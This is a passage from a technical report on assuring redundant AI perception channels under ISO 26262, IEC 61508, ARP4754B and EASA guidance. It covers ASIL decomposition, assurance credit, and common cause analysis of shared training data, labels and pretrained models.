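The method fails at the first step for an obstacle detector, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible camera image.

### The case for conventional protection and the case for diverse AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the strongest case for conventional protection. They start from the principle that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which is possible for a short braking routine but not for a large neural network. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them built and assured by conventional methods. They don't think a second network solves the problem, because they see no feasible way to validate that two networks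 fail independently. In a short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is needed.

A supporter of this view could add that even a crude conventional guard is worth having. A routine that detects only solid objects directly ahead will miss many hazards, but engineers can state which ones it covers and test that claim. They cannot specify in the same way which hazards a second network has learned to detect.

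The case for diverse AI channels is that perception often has no adequate conventional solution. Developers train networks to detect pedestrians because nobody has written a complete set of rules for which patterns of pixels show one. ISO/IEC observes that developers often use AI for phenomena that lack a scientific model. A conventional pedestrian detector would either miss many people or stop the vehicle for anything roughly the right shape. Cima and colleagues add that even a perfect monitor would only detect the main function's failures and could not perform its task. A vehicle that often stops unnecessarily is of little use, even if it stops safely. On this view, a second network with a different sensor gives more protection than a conventional channel that cannot do the task, even if nobody can prove that the two networks are fully independent.

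Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards for many systems, including self-driving cars, need AI to perceive their surroundings. For those guards, they look for ways to reduce the trust placed in any one network, such as diversity and several layers of defence.

The choice therefore depends on whether a monitor can measure the danger without recognising objects. GPS can show that a taxiing aircraft has left its path, and lidar with some geometric calculation can detect most large objects in front of a vehicle. Neither can tell that a child on the pavement is about to step into the road. Giving credit only to conventional protection would leave that hazard without an effective second channel. But a system that relied only on AI would have no conventional check for large objects, even though engineers know how to build one.

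### What developers of two-channel driving systems claim

The Israeli company Mobileye has made the best-known case for separate AI channels in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), which describes two complete driving systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Unlike in the usual merged design, each channel has to detect everything and build a full model of the surroundings by itself. Mobileye also uses more than one method within a channel. It detects other vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating their position from several cameras. Triangulation can work even when an object looks unfamiliar.

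Mobileye's safety methodology page states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, explains that Mobileye could therefore test each channel for tens of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole system for hundreds of millions. If each channel makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives one joint error in about 900 million hours.

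The article reports two objections. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for laying out its assumptions but doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the company assumed. He argued that someone would have to demonstrate this independence in practice. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, pointed out that the software that combines the channels adds its own failure modes.

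A small overlap between the two channels' errors would undo most of the benefit. If the radar and lidar channel also fails in 1 of every 100 serious camera errors, a joint error occurs about once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as if the channels failed independently. Testing each channel separately for 30,000 hours would not reveal this, because the test would produce only one or two camera errors to examine. Collecting 100 of them would take about 3 million hours.

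A second complete channel will still catch many errors that a single merged model would miss. This is a reason to design the channels independently, but multiplying their failure rates requires their failures to be statistically independent. In a later account of the company's approach, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient, and that the developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

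Other developers face the same difficulty. An industry group working on architectures for automated driving called sufficient independence between subsystems a key challenge, according to a preview of the Safetronic 2024 conference by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The group made how to argue that subsystems are sufficiently independent one of its next topics.

### What a monitor shares with the function it guards

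A monitor that contains no AI can still share causes of failure with the main function. Morikawa and Matsubara require developers to analyse both common cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other, and to remove the causes. In their view, the network can count as unrelated to safety only after developers have done this, and the monitor must then meet the safety level originally set for the network.

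A shared sensor is the easiest common cause of failure to find. In the taxiing example, GPS does not depend on the camera. But if the conventional vision algorithm uses the same camera as the network, a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

A monitor may also depend on the main function's model of the world. For instance, Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal rules for calculating safe distances to other road users. The rules use those road users' positions as input, so they cannot account for a pedestrian that perception has missed, and the vehicle drives on.

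Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. However, the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict in time that she would cross the car's path. A monitor that used the same predictions would not have triggered braking, but one that tracked any solid object, whatever its class, might have.

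The channels can also share assumptions about the environment. The stopping distance of 50 metres assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road. On ice, the vehicle might decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared and need 210 metres to stop. If the network was trained on dry roads and the monitor's designers assumed dry roads, both channels will brake too late on ice.

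### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm from a monitor can make a car brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision, or stop an aircraft on a taxiway and delay everyone behind it. Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms if the monitor checks often. A monitor that checks the road once a second and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 checks will stop the vehicle needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

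Developers who find a monitor's false alarms unacceptable may weaken the protection. Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second, which the company had designed it to do because of concern about false alarms. A safety case that gives credit for a monitor should therefore describe the thresholds and delays that will apply in service, since a test with stricter settings is weak evidence of how the product will perform.

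The conflict between safety and availability remains unresolved for automated driving. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) noted that no widely accepted architecture both ensured safety and kept the automated system as available as possible in complex conditions.

### A short decision procedure

The following steps apply to each hazard separately, because one product may need different protection for different hazards.

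1. List the measurements that would reveal the danger in time. If conventional sensors and calculations can supply them, use a conventional monitor.
2. Check that the backup action is safe throughout the operational design domain. If stopping can itself be dangerous, add a second channel that can continue the task.
3. If the danger is too complex for a conventional monitor, look for a conventional method that covers part of it, such as large solid objects, and use it for that part.
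4. For what remains, use AI channels with different sensors, training data and development teams. Do not multiply their failure probabilities without evidence of how often they fail together.
5. Write down everything the channels or the monitor still share, including the specification and assumptions about the weather or the road. Remove each shared cause or justify keeping it.
6. Estimate the false alarms of the complete design. If they are frequent enough that someone will want to delay or disable the protection, change the design before relying on it.
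7. Duplicate the hardware wherever the loss of a computer or power supply would be dangerous, and claim protection only against hardware failures for the copies.

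## Deciding how much assurance credit redundancy can earn

Building a component to a high assurance level takes more analysis, testing and documentation than building it to a low one. Several standards let a developer build two independent channels to a lower level than the whole function needs. This saving, often called assurance credit, depends on the channels being independent. If they share a flaw, the developer has done less work on each and may have gained little protection.

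### ASIL decomposition in cars

ISO 26262 rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. The rating depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. QM (quality management) is the level below ASIL A, for parts that need only ordinary good engineering.

ASIL decomposition, in Part 9 of the standard, replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, which may have lower levels.

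| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) and A(D), B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) and A(C), or C(C) and QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) and A(B), or B(B) and QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) and QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in each pair add up to the original level. The letter in brackets shows the original level because some duties still depend on it.

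Each of the two requirements must achieve the safety goal on its own. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a set of slides for engineers, adds that both elements must adopt the same safe state. A camera channel that brakes and a lidar channel that only sounds a warning would not qualify.

The elements must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, the two requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, so each channel of an ASIL D function would have to meet ASIL D. Under Part 9, two identical devices or programs get no ASIL reduction for systematic failures unless an analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent or that their common causes of failure lead to a safe state.

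The credit applies only to systematic failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, stresses this and warns that some companies have not applied the method as the standard intended. The targets for random hardware failures do not change. FS Micro's *Article #56*, a question-and-answer page on functional safety, gives the example of a microcontroller rated QM(D), which has no safety requirements for systematic failures but keeps the ASIL D target for random hardware failures. The developer must also integrate the two channels at the original level. A part both channels depend on, such as the brake actuator, gets no reduction.

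Developers normally argue that a car's redundant subsystems are independent before it goes on sale. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on checking their independence and diversity at runtime, so that a car can safely accept new components. For neural networks, such a check would need records of each model's training data and base model, because it could not determine a model's origin from its output signals.

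### The combining rule in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 rates an element's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4, a measure of confidence that its protection against systematic faults is good enough for a function at the corresponding SIL. Part 2 lets a developer treat two elements with the same rating as one element rated a level higher. Two SC 2 obstacle detectors could therefore support a SIL 3 emergency stop on a warehouse truck.

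The rule applies only if a systematic fault in one element cannot defeat the safety function without a second fault in the other. The two detectors meet this condition if the truck stops when either one reports a person. If the truck stops only when both report one, a miss by either detector defeats the function, and the pair earns no credit.

The developer must also justify the independence of the elements with a common cause analysis. The analysis has to show that the chance of interference between the elements, or between them and their environment, is low enough for the SIL of the whole function. The standard suggests using different methods to reach the same result, using different technologies, and avoiding shared parts, support services and maintenance procedures. An analyst following these suggestions could overlook a shared training dataset, because a dataset is not a part or a service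 in the usual sense.

Developers can use the credit only once. They cannot combine SC 1 detectors into SC 2 pairs and then combine the pairs to reach SC 3. ISO 26262, by contrast, allows repeated decomposition, so a developer could in principle spread an ASIL D requirement over four ASIL A(D) elements. If these elements were neural networks, the developer would have to show that all four are sufficiently independent. Each additional network would make this harder if developers in the field rely on the same few public datasets and base models.

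### Level allocation for aircraft functions

ARP4754B, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B, is the main guideline for developing aircraft systems. It bases a function's development assurance level (DAL) on the worst effect of a failure. A function whose failure could be catastrophic needs DAL A, and the levels for hazardous, major and minor effects are B, C and D.

The developer then identifies which functions or components, called members, would have to go wrong together to cause the failure. A member that could cause it alone gets the full level. If the failure requires errors in two or more independent members, the guideline offers two options:

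- One member gets the full level. The others get the level that matches the worst effect of their own errors, but no lower than C for a catastrophic failure or D for a hazardous one.
- Two members each get one level less than the full level. Any others follow the same rule as in the first option.

A function with a catastrophic failure effect can therefore have one DAL A member and one DAL C member, or two DAL B members.

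ARP4754B distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the functions differ, which makes a shared error in their requirements less likely. For instance, wheel brakes and thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing in different ways. Item development independence means that developers built the components differently, which makes a shared design or programming error less likely. Two teams that write different programs from the same requirements can claim only item development independence.

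Neural networks blur this distinction. Two teams that use different model architectures have some item development independence. But the labelled training images serve partly as a requirement because they define what counts as an obstacle. If both teams use the same images, their networks can share a requirement error even though nobody wrote that requirement down. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) gives further recommendations on applying the guideline, but these are not regulatory requirements.

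### EASA's ceiling for AI

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 limits the assurance level that an AI constituent of an aircraft may have. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft industry standard, defines a machine-learning constituent as one or more models, plus the data processing needed to run them, that developers treat as a single entity for assurance.

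EASA will not initially accept applications whose AI constituents contain DAL A or B components, citing limited experience with the guidance and a current lack of agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It also allows no level reduction for components inside a constituent, so if a developer packages three networks and a voter as one AI constituent, each network has to meet the constituent's full level. If a system has several AI constituents, however, the safety analysis may assign them different levels.

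The table combines this ceiling with the ARP4754B options.

| Worst effect of a failure | Two AI channels in separate constituents | One conventional channel and one AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | DAL B for each, which is above the ceiling | DAL A conventional, DAL C AI |
| Hazardous | DAL C for each, which is at the ceiling | DAL B conventional, DAL C or D AI |

The ceiling rules out a pair of AI channels where failure would be catastrophic, however different the channels are. Two independent DAL C networks could be acceptable where failure would be hazardous. EASA's passage on allocating levels does not mention training data, so the outcome would depend on the applicant's argument for independence and how closely EASA examined it.

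Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer read the ban on reductions broadly in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In their view, a machine-learning component gets no credit just for being a small part of a larger system and must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to apply the rule.

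### The draft standard and newer documents

The August 2025 draft of ED-324/ARP6983 similarly excludes machine-learning components that the safety assessment assigns a level above DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE say they set this limit because the technology is new and its risks are uncertain. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

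The draft allows more than EASA does for air traffic systems on the ground. These systems have their own scales, on which 1 is the strictest. The draft goes up to software assurance level (SWAL) 2 and assurance level (AL) 3, and EASA initially excludes both. A developer of a SWAL 2 tool for air traffic controllers could therefore follow the draft and still fall outside what EASA accepts.

The draft could change before publication, since the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

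EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, but it did not mention a change to the 2024 ceiling. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, says that the rules should maintain the current level of safety, but it does not mention assurance levels. Applicants cannot assume that the ceiling will stay where it is or that it will rise, so they should agree on an assurance level with EASA early.

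The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with low-risk functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function has DAL D, the pilot makes the decision, and no second channel is needed to justify a lower level. The FAA research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) already addresses the strictest level, but it does not approve any product.

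### Technology classes and usage levels

Outside aviation, the 2024 ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety offers another way to decide how far existing rules apply. It classifies an AI component by what the component does (its usage level) and by how well engineers can assure it. The report presents the scheme as an example, so companies can adapt it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
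|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automated decisions | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty lidar |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that sets braking thresholds |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
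| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that slows the car early, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

The technology classes describe how well engineers can assure the component. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional-safety standards. A Class II component needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, even additional methods cannot provide the necessary properties. One component can contain elements from several classes. In ISO/IEC's example, a neural network runs on ordinary C++ libraries. The libraries are Class I, but the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

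At usage levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs a tailored set of requirements. For Class III components at those levels, there was no known sufficient set in 2024, according to the report. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class because segregation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function.

The classification has no rule for combining channels, so two Class III networks don't become a Class II system. A second channel can still help by changing the first one's usage level. If a conventional detector reduces the risk to an acceptable level by itself and a neural network provides extra protection, the network may move from level A1 to level C, which includes AI that adds risk reduction but whose failure is not critical. This resembles the D(D) and QM(D) split in cars, where the D(D) channel carries the whole safety requirement.

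### An ASIL D braking function with two neural networks

Suppose a driverless car must brake for pedestrians. A miss could kill someone, the car meets pedestrians constantly, and there is no driver to take over, so the function is rated ASIL D. The maker splits the requirement between a camera network and a lidar network, each assigned ASIL B(D). The car brakes if either network reports a pedestrian. Different teams built the networks with different architectures, but 80% of the scenes in each training set come from the same recorded drives.

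| Condition | Evidence on paper | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel achieves the safety goal alone | Either network can trigger full braking | Only for pedestrians the network recognises |
| Both channels lead to the same safe state | Both bring the car to a standstill | Yes |
| One channel's fault does not spread to the other | Separate sensors, processors and power supplies | Yes |
| Hardware failure targets stay at ASIL D | Calculation for the complete system | Yes |
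| Shared parts meet ASIL D | ASIL D brake actuator and triggering logic | Yes |
| No shared cause makes both channels fail | Different teams and architectures | Not shown, because the training scenes overlap |

This maker has used different kinds of model in its channels but trained them on mostly the same data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an analysis of ISO 26262, points out that machine-learning channels can be diverse in both model and training data. An assessor who checked only the wiring, the hardware calculations and the organisation chart would find little wrong and would miss the shared data.

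The case for decomposition is that the system would fail only if two separate mistakes affected the same demand. A gap in the shared recordings, such as a lack of wheelchair users at night, is a single mistake that affects both networks. More testing will not expose the gap if the test scenes come from the same drives.

Suppose each network misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters. If half of each network's misses come from the same gap in the data, both will miss the same 500 or so pedestrians. The second network then only halves the misses, but the maker has used it to justify developing both networks less rigorously.

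A second problem with the argument is that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A network that runs as trained but still misses a pedestrian may not have malfunctioned in this sense.

The maker can interpret the miss in two ways, and neither supports the credit. If the miss is a malfunction, the shared data are a possible common cause, and the maker has not shown sufficient independence. If it is a performance limitation, it falls under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. That standard does not use ASILs, so the maker has no level to divide between the channels. According to SAE's advance notice, which lists the 2019 decomposition paper as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019),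 the paper extends the analysis of dependent failures to such limitations. This would bring shared misses into the analysis, but it would not prove that the networks miss different pedestrians.

If the two networks are not sufficiently independent, both must meet the original ASIL D. Morikawa and Matsubara reached a similar conclusion about redundant networks. They knew of no method except ASIL decomposition for lowering a learned component's level after the hazard analysis, so each network might need measures for the original level. They overlooked the combining rule in IEC 61508, but that rule also requires independence. The maker could collect separate training data for each network and then test whether both still miss the same cases. Until it has evidence of independence, the second network is a useful precaution but does not justify a lower ASIL.

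### The same function with a conventional second channel

The maker could instead keep the camera network and replace the lidar network with a hand-written routine that brakes for any solid object taller than 30 centimetres in the car's path. This routine would detect a wheelchair user at night despite the gap in the recorded drives.

The routine may be much worse than the network overall and still be a better second channel than another network. Suppose it misses 1 in 100 pedestrians, ten times as many as the network. If its misses are unrelated to the network's, both channels miss the pedestrian in about 10 of a million encounters, compared with 500 for the two networks. Even if the routine misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the network misses, both channels miss the pedestrian in only 100 of a million encounters.

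The independence argument is also easier to check, because an assessor can read the routine and list what it shares with the network, such as the written specification and the speed signal.

However, a conventional channel does not earn credit automatically. Under the D(D) and QM(D) split, the routine would have to achieve the whole safety goal at ASIL D, and it cannot do that if it misses a person lying on the road. Under the B(D) and B(D) split, the routine would still have to achieve the goal without the network, and there would have to be convincing evidence that the network meets ASIL B.

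The maker can deal with this by dividing the hazard into two cases. For objects taller than 30 centimetres, the routine must meet the requirement at ASIL D, and the network provides extra protection without needing its own ASIL. Only the network can detect a person lying on the road, so redundancy earns no credit in that case. The maker would have to assure the network to ASIL D for that case, add a sensor and routine that can detect low objects, or restrict the car to roads and speeds at which the risk is acceptable without either measure.

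## Searching for common causes, including shared data and models

A developer who claims that two channels are independent has to search for anything that could make them fail together. Car engineers call this search dependent failure analysis, and aircraft engineers call it common mode analysis. In both industries the search is qualitative, so analysts work from drawings, specifications and development records and do not calculate a probability. Other safety calculations depend on the result. *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis* (2007) notes that analysts usually assume that components fail independently, and that their estimates are too optimistic when this is wrong. It also calls the search extremely complex, because common causes can arise in design, manufacturing, installation and operation.

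### Dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262

Part 9 of ISO 26262 has a clause on dependent failures, which include common cause failures and cascading failures, and an annex on how to identify them. According to exida, a functional-safety consultancy, the purpose of analyzing them is to find out whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent.

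In practice, the analysis has four steps:

1. List every pair of elements that the safety argument treats as independent, such as the two channels of an ASIL decomposition, or a monitor and the function it checks.
2. List what the two elements share, from power supplies to development tools.
3. Judge whether each shared item could plausibly make both elements fail in any situation in which the car operates.
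4. Remove the shared item, control its effects, or record why a joint failure is not plausible.

Embitel, an engineering company, describes a typical worksheet for this, with one tab for common cause failures and another for cascading failures. Engineers also have to explain why they chose each pair of elements. Suppose two obstacle detectors draw power from the same battery. The engineers could add a second battery, or keep the shared one and make its failure safe by designing the brakes to engage whenever power is lost.

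### Common mode analysis in ARP4761A

Appendix M of ARP4761A, the main guideline for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, describes common mode analysis. *Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety* (Ruan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure.

Analysts begin with a general checklist of common causes. They then look for independence claims in the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. An AND gate in the tree marks where several failures must occur together. If an aircraft loses a signal only when computer X and computer Y both fail, the AND gate implies that X and Y fail independently. The analysts check each claim against the checklist. If they find no common cause, they submit the design documents that support the claim. Otherwise, the developer changes the design or improves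 manufacturing quality.

The aviation authorities of Brazil, the EU, the US and Canada (ANAC, EASA, the FAA and TCCA) found that this procedure offers limited help with development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Their joint team worked on the problem until April 2025 and published *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. The authorities recommend separately assessing whether a single development error could invalidate an independence claim and cause a catastrophe.

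Applicants must both reduce the number of errors through disciplined development and tolerate an error that remains. Under this approach, showing that the data team worked carefully would not be enough to answer a question about shared training data. Applicants may use fault trees to trace development errors but must not assign probabilities to those errors. A measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore not show whether two networks share a cause of failure.

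For each independence claim, the authorities suggest recording where an error could defeat it, what would happen, where the error could come from, which protections exist and what exposure remains. Their example is a hypothetical flap system whose command and monitoring computers use the same interface chip, so one design error in the chip could corrupt the flap position data from both. This risk is acceptable in the example because the receiving system checks each message with a checksum, rejects corrupted data and uses a safe default value.

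In another entry, a single processor runs both a function needed to release the flap brakes and the monitor that should detect when the flaps do not respond. One processor error could disable both, so the developer has to change the design.

The checksum solution would not work if two networks missed the same person. Each network would send a correctly formed message that the path is clear, and the receiving system would accept it.

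### What the traditional checklists cover

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sorts the possible causes of dependent failures into seven groups. The AI examples in the table are not from the standard, but they show where an analyst could place AI-related causes.

| Group | Conventional example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | One power supply feeds both processors | Both networks run on one AI accelerator chip |
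| Shared information input | Both controllers use one speed sensor | Both networks use one camera |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Heat stops both processors | Low sun blinds both cameras |
| Systematic coupling | One software tool puts the same bug in both programs | Both networks learn from the same wrong labels |
| Components of identical type | Both channels contain the same microcontroller | Both networks contain the same pretrained model |
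| Communication | A corrupted message from one element misleads the other | One network uses the other's wrong output |
| Unintended interface | One program overwrites the other's memory | One network uses up memory that the other needs |

Ruan and colleagues reproduce an aviation checklist that covers power, hydraulics and ventilation, hardware, software and materials, manufacturers, staff and procedures, and environmental effects such as radiation, temperature and vibration. ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA also list errors in requirements. In a note on their flap example, they tell applicants to consider shared development tools, libraries and models. In aircraft development, "model" usually means an engineering design model, and the authorities do not discuss machine learning.

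Neither checklist names training data, labels or pretrained models. This omission matters because analysts use checklists to catch what they would otherwise forget. An electronics engineer who reads "common manufacturer" will check who made the chips, but is much less likely to ask who labelled the images. An experienced analyst could still cover these items under "systematic coupling" or "procedures", which are broad terms, and the ARP4761A questionnaire is meant to be adapted to each project.

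### What the AI documents add

ISO/IEC's 2024 report on functional safety and AI comes closest to filling this gap. Clause 10.2.4 recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely. Its list of ways to make channels differ usefully supplements the older checklists by including separate labelling rules and different training data, along with different teams, problem formulations, hardware, sensing, self-checks and AI technologies. It does not mention pretrained models, simulators, test sets, updates or the definition of the operational design domain. It also lists ways to make channels differ, whereas a common cause analysis looks for what they share, so a developer can choose several differences from the list without examining what the channels still have in common. ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA address this problem for aircraft by requiring applicants who rely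 on diversity to describe both what differs and what stays the same or similar.

ISO/IEC adds that developers can measure diversity in many ways and asks whether these measures are suitable for choosing which models to combine. It does not set a minimum amount of diversity.

For cars, the natural place to look for more detail is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its free preview contains only the contents list and introduction, which show the subjects covered but not the requirements. No heading mentions dependent failures, common causes, diversity or independence. According to the introduction, the specification adapts the ISO/IEC report's redundancy patterns to road vehicles. The contents list includes a safety analysis of datasets and a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, so the full text may well help an analyst find shared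 causes.

ISO's more detailed contents list, from an August 2024 draft, includes an annex comparing machine learning with the requirements of ISO 26262. The annex's headings cover only Part 4, on systems, and Part 6, on software, while dependent failure analysis is in Part 9. A car maker still has to carry out that analysis, but the headings do not indicate any version of it for AI.

The draft also lists transfer learning among its "training safety measures". In transfer learning, a developer starts from a model that has already learned another task. This can improve a single network, but two channels that start from the same model have a common cause of failure.

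Developers can also overlook the question of independence when they set performance targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. If the maker derives the targets for two networks by multiplying their miss rates, it has assumed the misses are independent before anyone applies ISO/PAS 8800. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked use case for the specification, but it covers a single machine-learning component that recognises traffic signs, so it does not show how to compare two.

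A few research papers address parts of the problem. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) assigns machine-learning tasks to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires and illustrates each document with an example from a lane-detection system. It also cites earlier work that identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision. Analysts could use such a catalogue to check their own list of shared errors for omissions.

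*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) agrees that carefully planning training can make channels more diverse, but finds very little practical advice on how to do it efficiently.

### An inventory for two object-detection networks

Suppose a driverless warehouse truck stops if either of two networks detects a person. The truck's maker built network A, and a supplier built network B. Each network has a backbone, which turns the image into features such as edges and shapes, and a head, which uses those features to locate people. The heads have different architectures, but both networks use the same pretrained backbone and the same forward camera.

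| Shared item | Error it could cause or hide | Evidence to ask for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Low sun through a loading door hides a person from both networks | Mounting drawings, recordings in glare | Give one network a lidar |
| Raw data source | Both miss people in cold-store clothing, because nobody recorded any | List of sites and dates, counts by type of clothing, search for duplicate images | Record at other sites, including cold stores |
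| Annotation guideline and vendor | Annotators skip people who are more than half hidden, so both networks learn to ignore them | Text of the guideline, names of vendors, a sample with labels from a second vendor | Write new rules for one network and use another vendor |
| Pretrained backbone | Neither network separates grey overalls from grey shelving | Name, version and checksum of the starting model | Start one network from a model with different pretraining data |
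| Loss function, the formula that training minimises | Both neglect small, distant people in favour of large objects | Training settings, miss rates by distance | Penalise missed people more heavily, or give one network a different task |
| Simulator | Both learn from artificial people who always stand upright | Version, list of figures and poses, comparison with real images | Use real recordings or another simulator for one network |
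| Definition of the operational design domain | It omits the wet loading yard, so neither network learns to handle reflections | Definition, site survey, accident records | Add the yard to the definition, training and tests, or keep the truck out of it |
| Test set | It contains no crouching people, so nobody notices that both networks miss them | Origin of the test images, overlap with training data | Have a separate team collect tests and add rare hazards |
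| Update pipeline | A faulty image-conversion step degrades both networks in one release | Release procedure, update records | Update one network at a time and keep the old version available |

A shared test set can hide a failure common to both networks, although it does not cause the failure. ISO/IEC suggests including rare, high-impact events in input data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. A crouching worker could then appear in hundreds of test images even if trucks rarely encounter one.

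For the data row, the analyst needs to ask what is missing from both training sets, as well as confirm that they contain different images. The supplier might have recorded at ten other warehouses, all of them heated. The datasets would then have no images in common, but neither would show anyone in cold-store clothing.

Developers could automate part of the search. Ruan and colleagues label each component in a model of the system with its power supply, location and manufacturer. Their program traces the paths along which faults spread and flags components that should be independent but have the same type or label. In a flight computer, it flagged two processors of the same make on the same power supply. The same method could flag networks A and B if their labels included the dataset, annotation vendor and backbone. The method can only find shared features that someone has recorded, so the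 developer has to keep those records from the start.

Applied to the backbone, the aviation authorities' format might produce this entry:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which claim is at stake? | Networks A and B miss different people |
| Where could an error defeat it? | In the pretrained backbone that both use |
| What would happen? | Both miss a person in grey overalls, and the truck does not stop |
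| Where could the error come from? | The pretraining images contained few people who blend into the background |
| What protects against it, and what remains? | Each network had further training on warehouse images, which gives partial protection. Joint misses remain possible, so the supplier must change network B's backbone |

The maker cannot remove every shared item. Both networks have to work in the same building, for instance, so they need largely the same operational design domain. The maker has to justify what remains, and the arguments that ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA consider for aircraft are hard to apply to a neural network. Simplicity is an argument only for parts that engineers can fully analyse and test, which excludes deep networks. Additional testing is another, but the authorities do not accept it as a substitute for protection in the design. They also consider action by the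 crew, but a driverless truck has no crew. Service history could be used in principle, but the authorities warn that it is difficult to prove from it that no common error remains, and retraining a network would weaken that evidence further.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Models with different architectures can still share errors. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests creating diversity through different architectures, different subsets of the data or different random starting values for training, and describes the resulting models as making independent errors. But none of these differences fills a gap in the original data. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) proposes identical AI components that accept a result only when they agree. Its practical example is Waymo's redundant braking, steering and positioning systems, where duplicates do protect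 against worn or broken parts. However, two copies of a network can both miss the same person, and checking whether they agree would not catch the error.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks specifically to make different mistakes and still could not confirm that the networks were independent. ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA want diversity to target a particular weakness. For the warehouse truck, an analyst could ask the supplier which people network B would detect, because of its different head, that the other network would miss. If the supplier cannot name any or show them in tests, the different architecture is weak evidence of independence.

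Knowledge distillation can also introduce a common cause of failure. In this technique, which ISO/IEC describes as a way to simplify models, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If networks A and B both learned from the same large model, both may have copied its mistakes, even if their architectures and training images differ completely. The inventory should therefore also record the source of any automatically generated labels.

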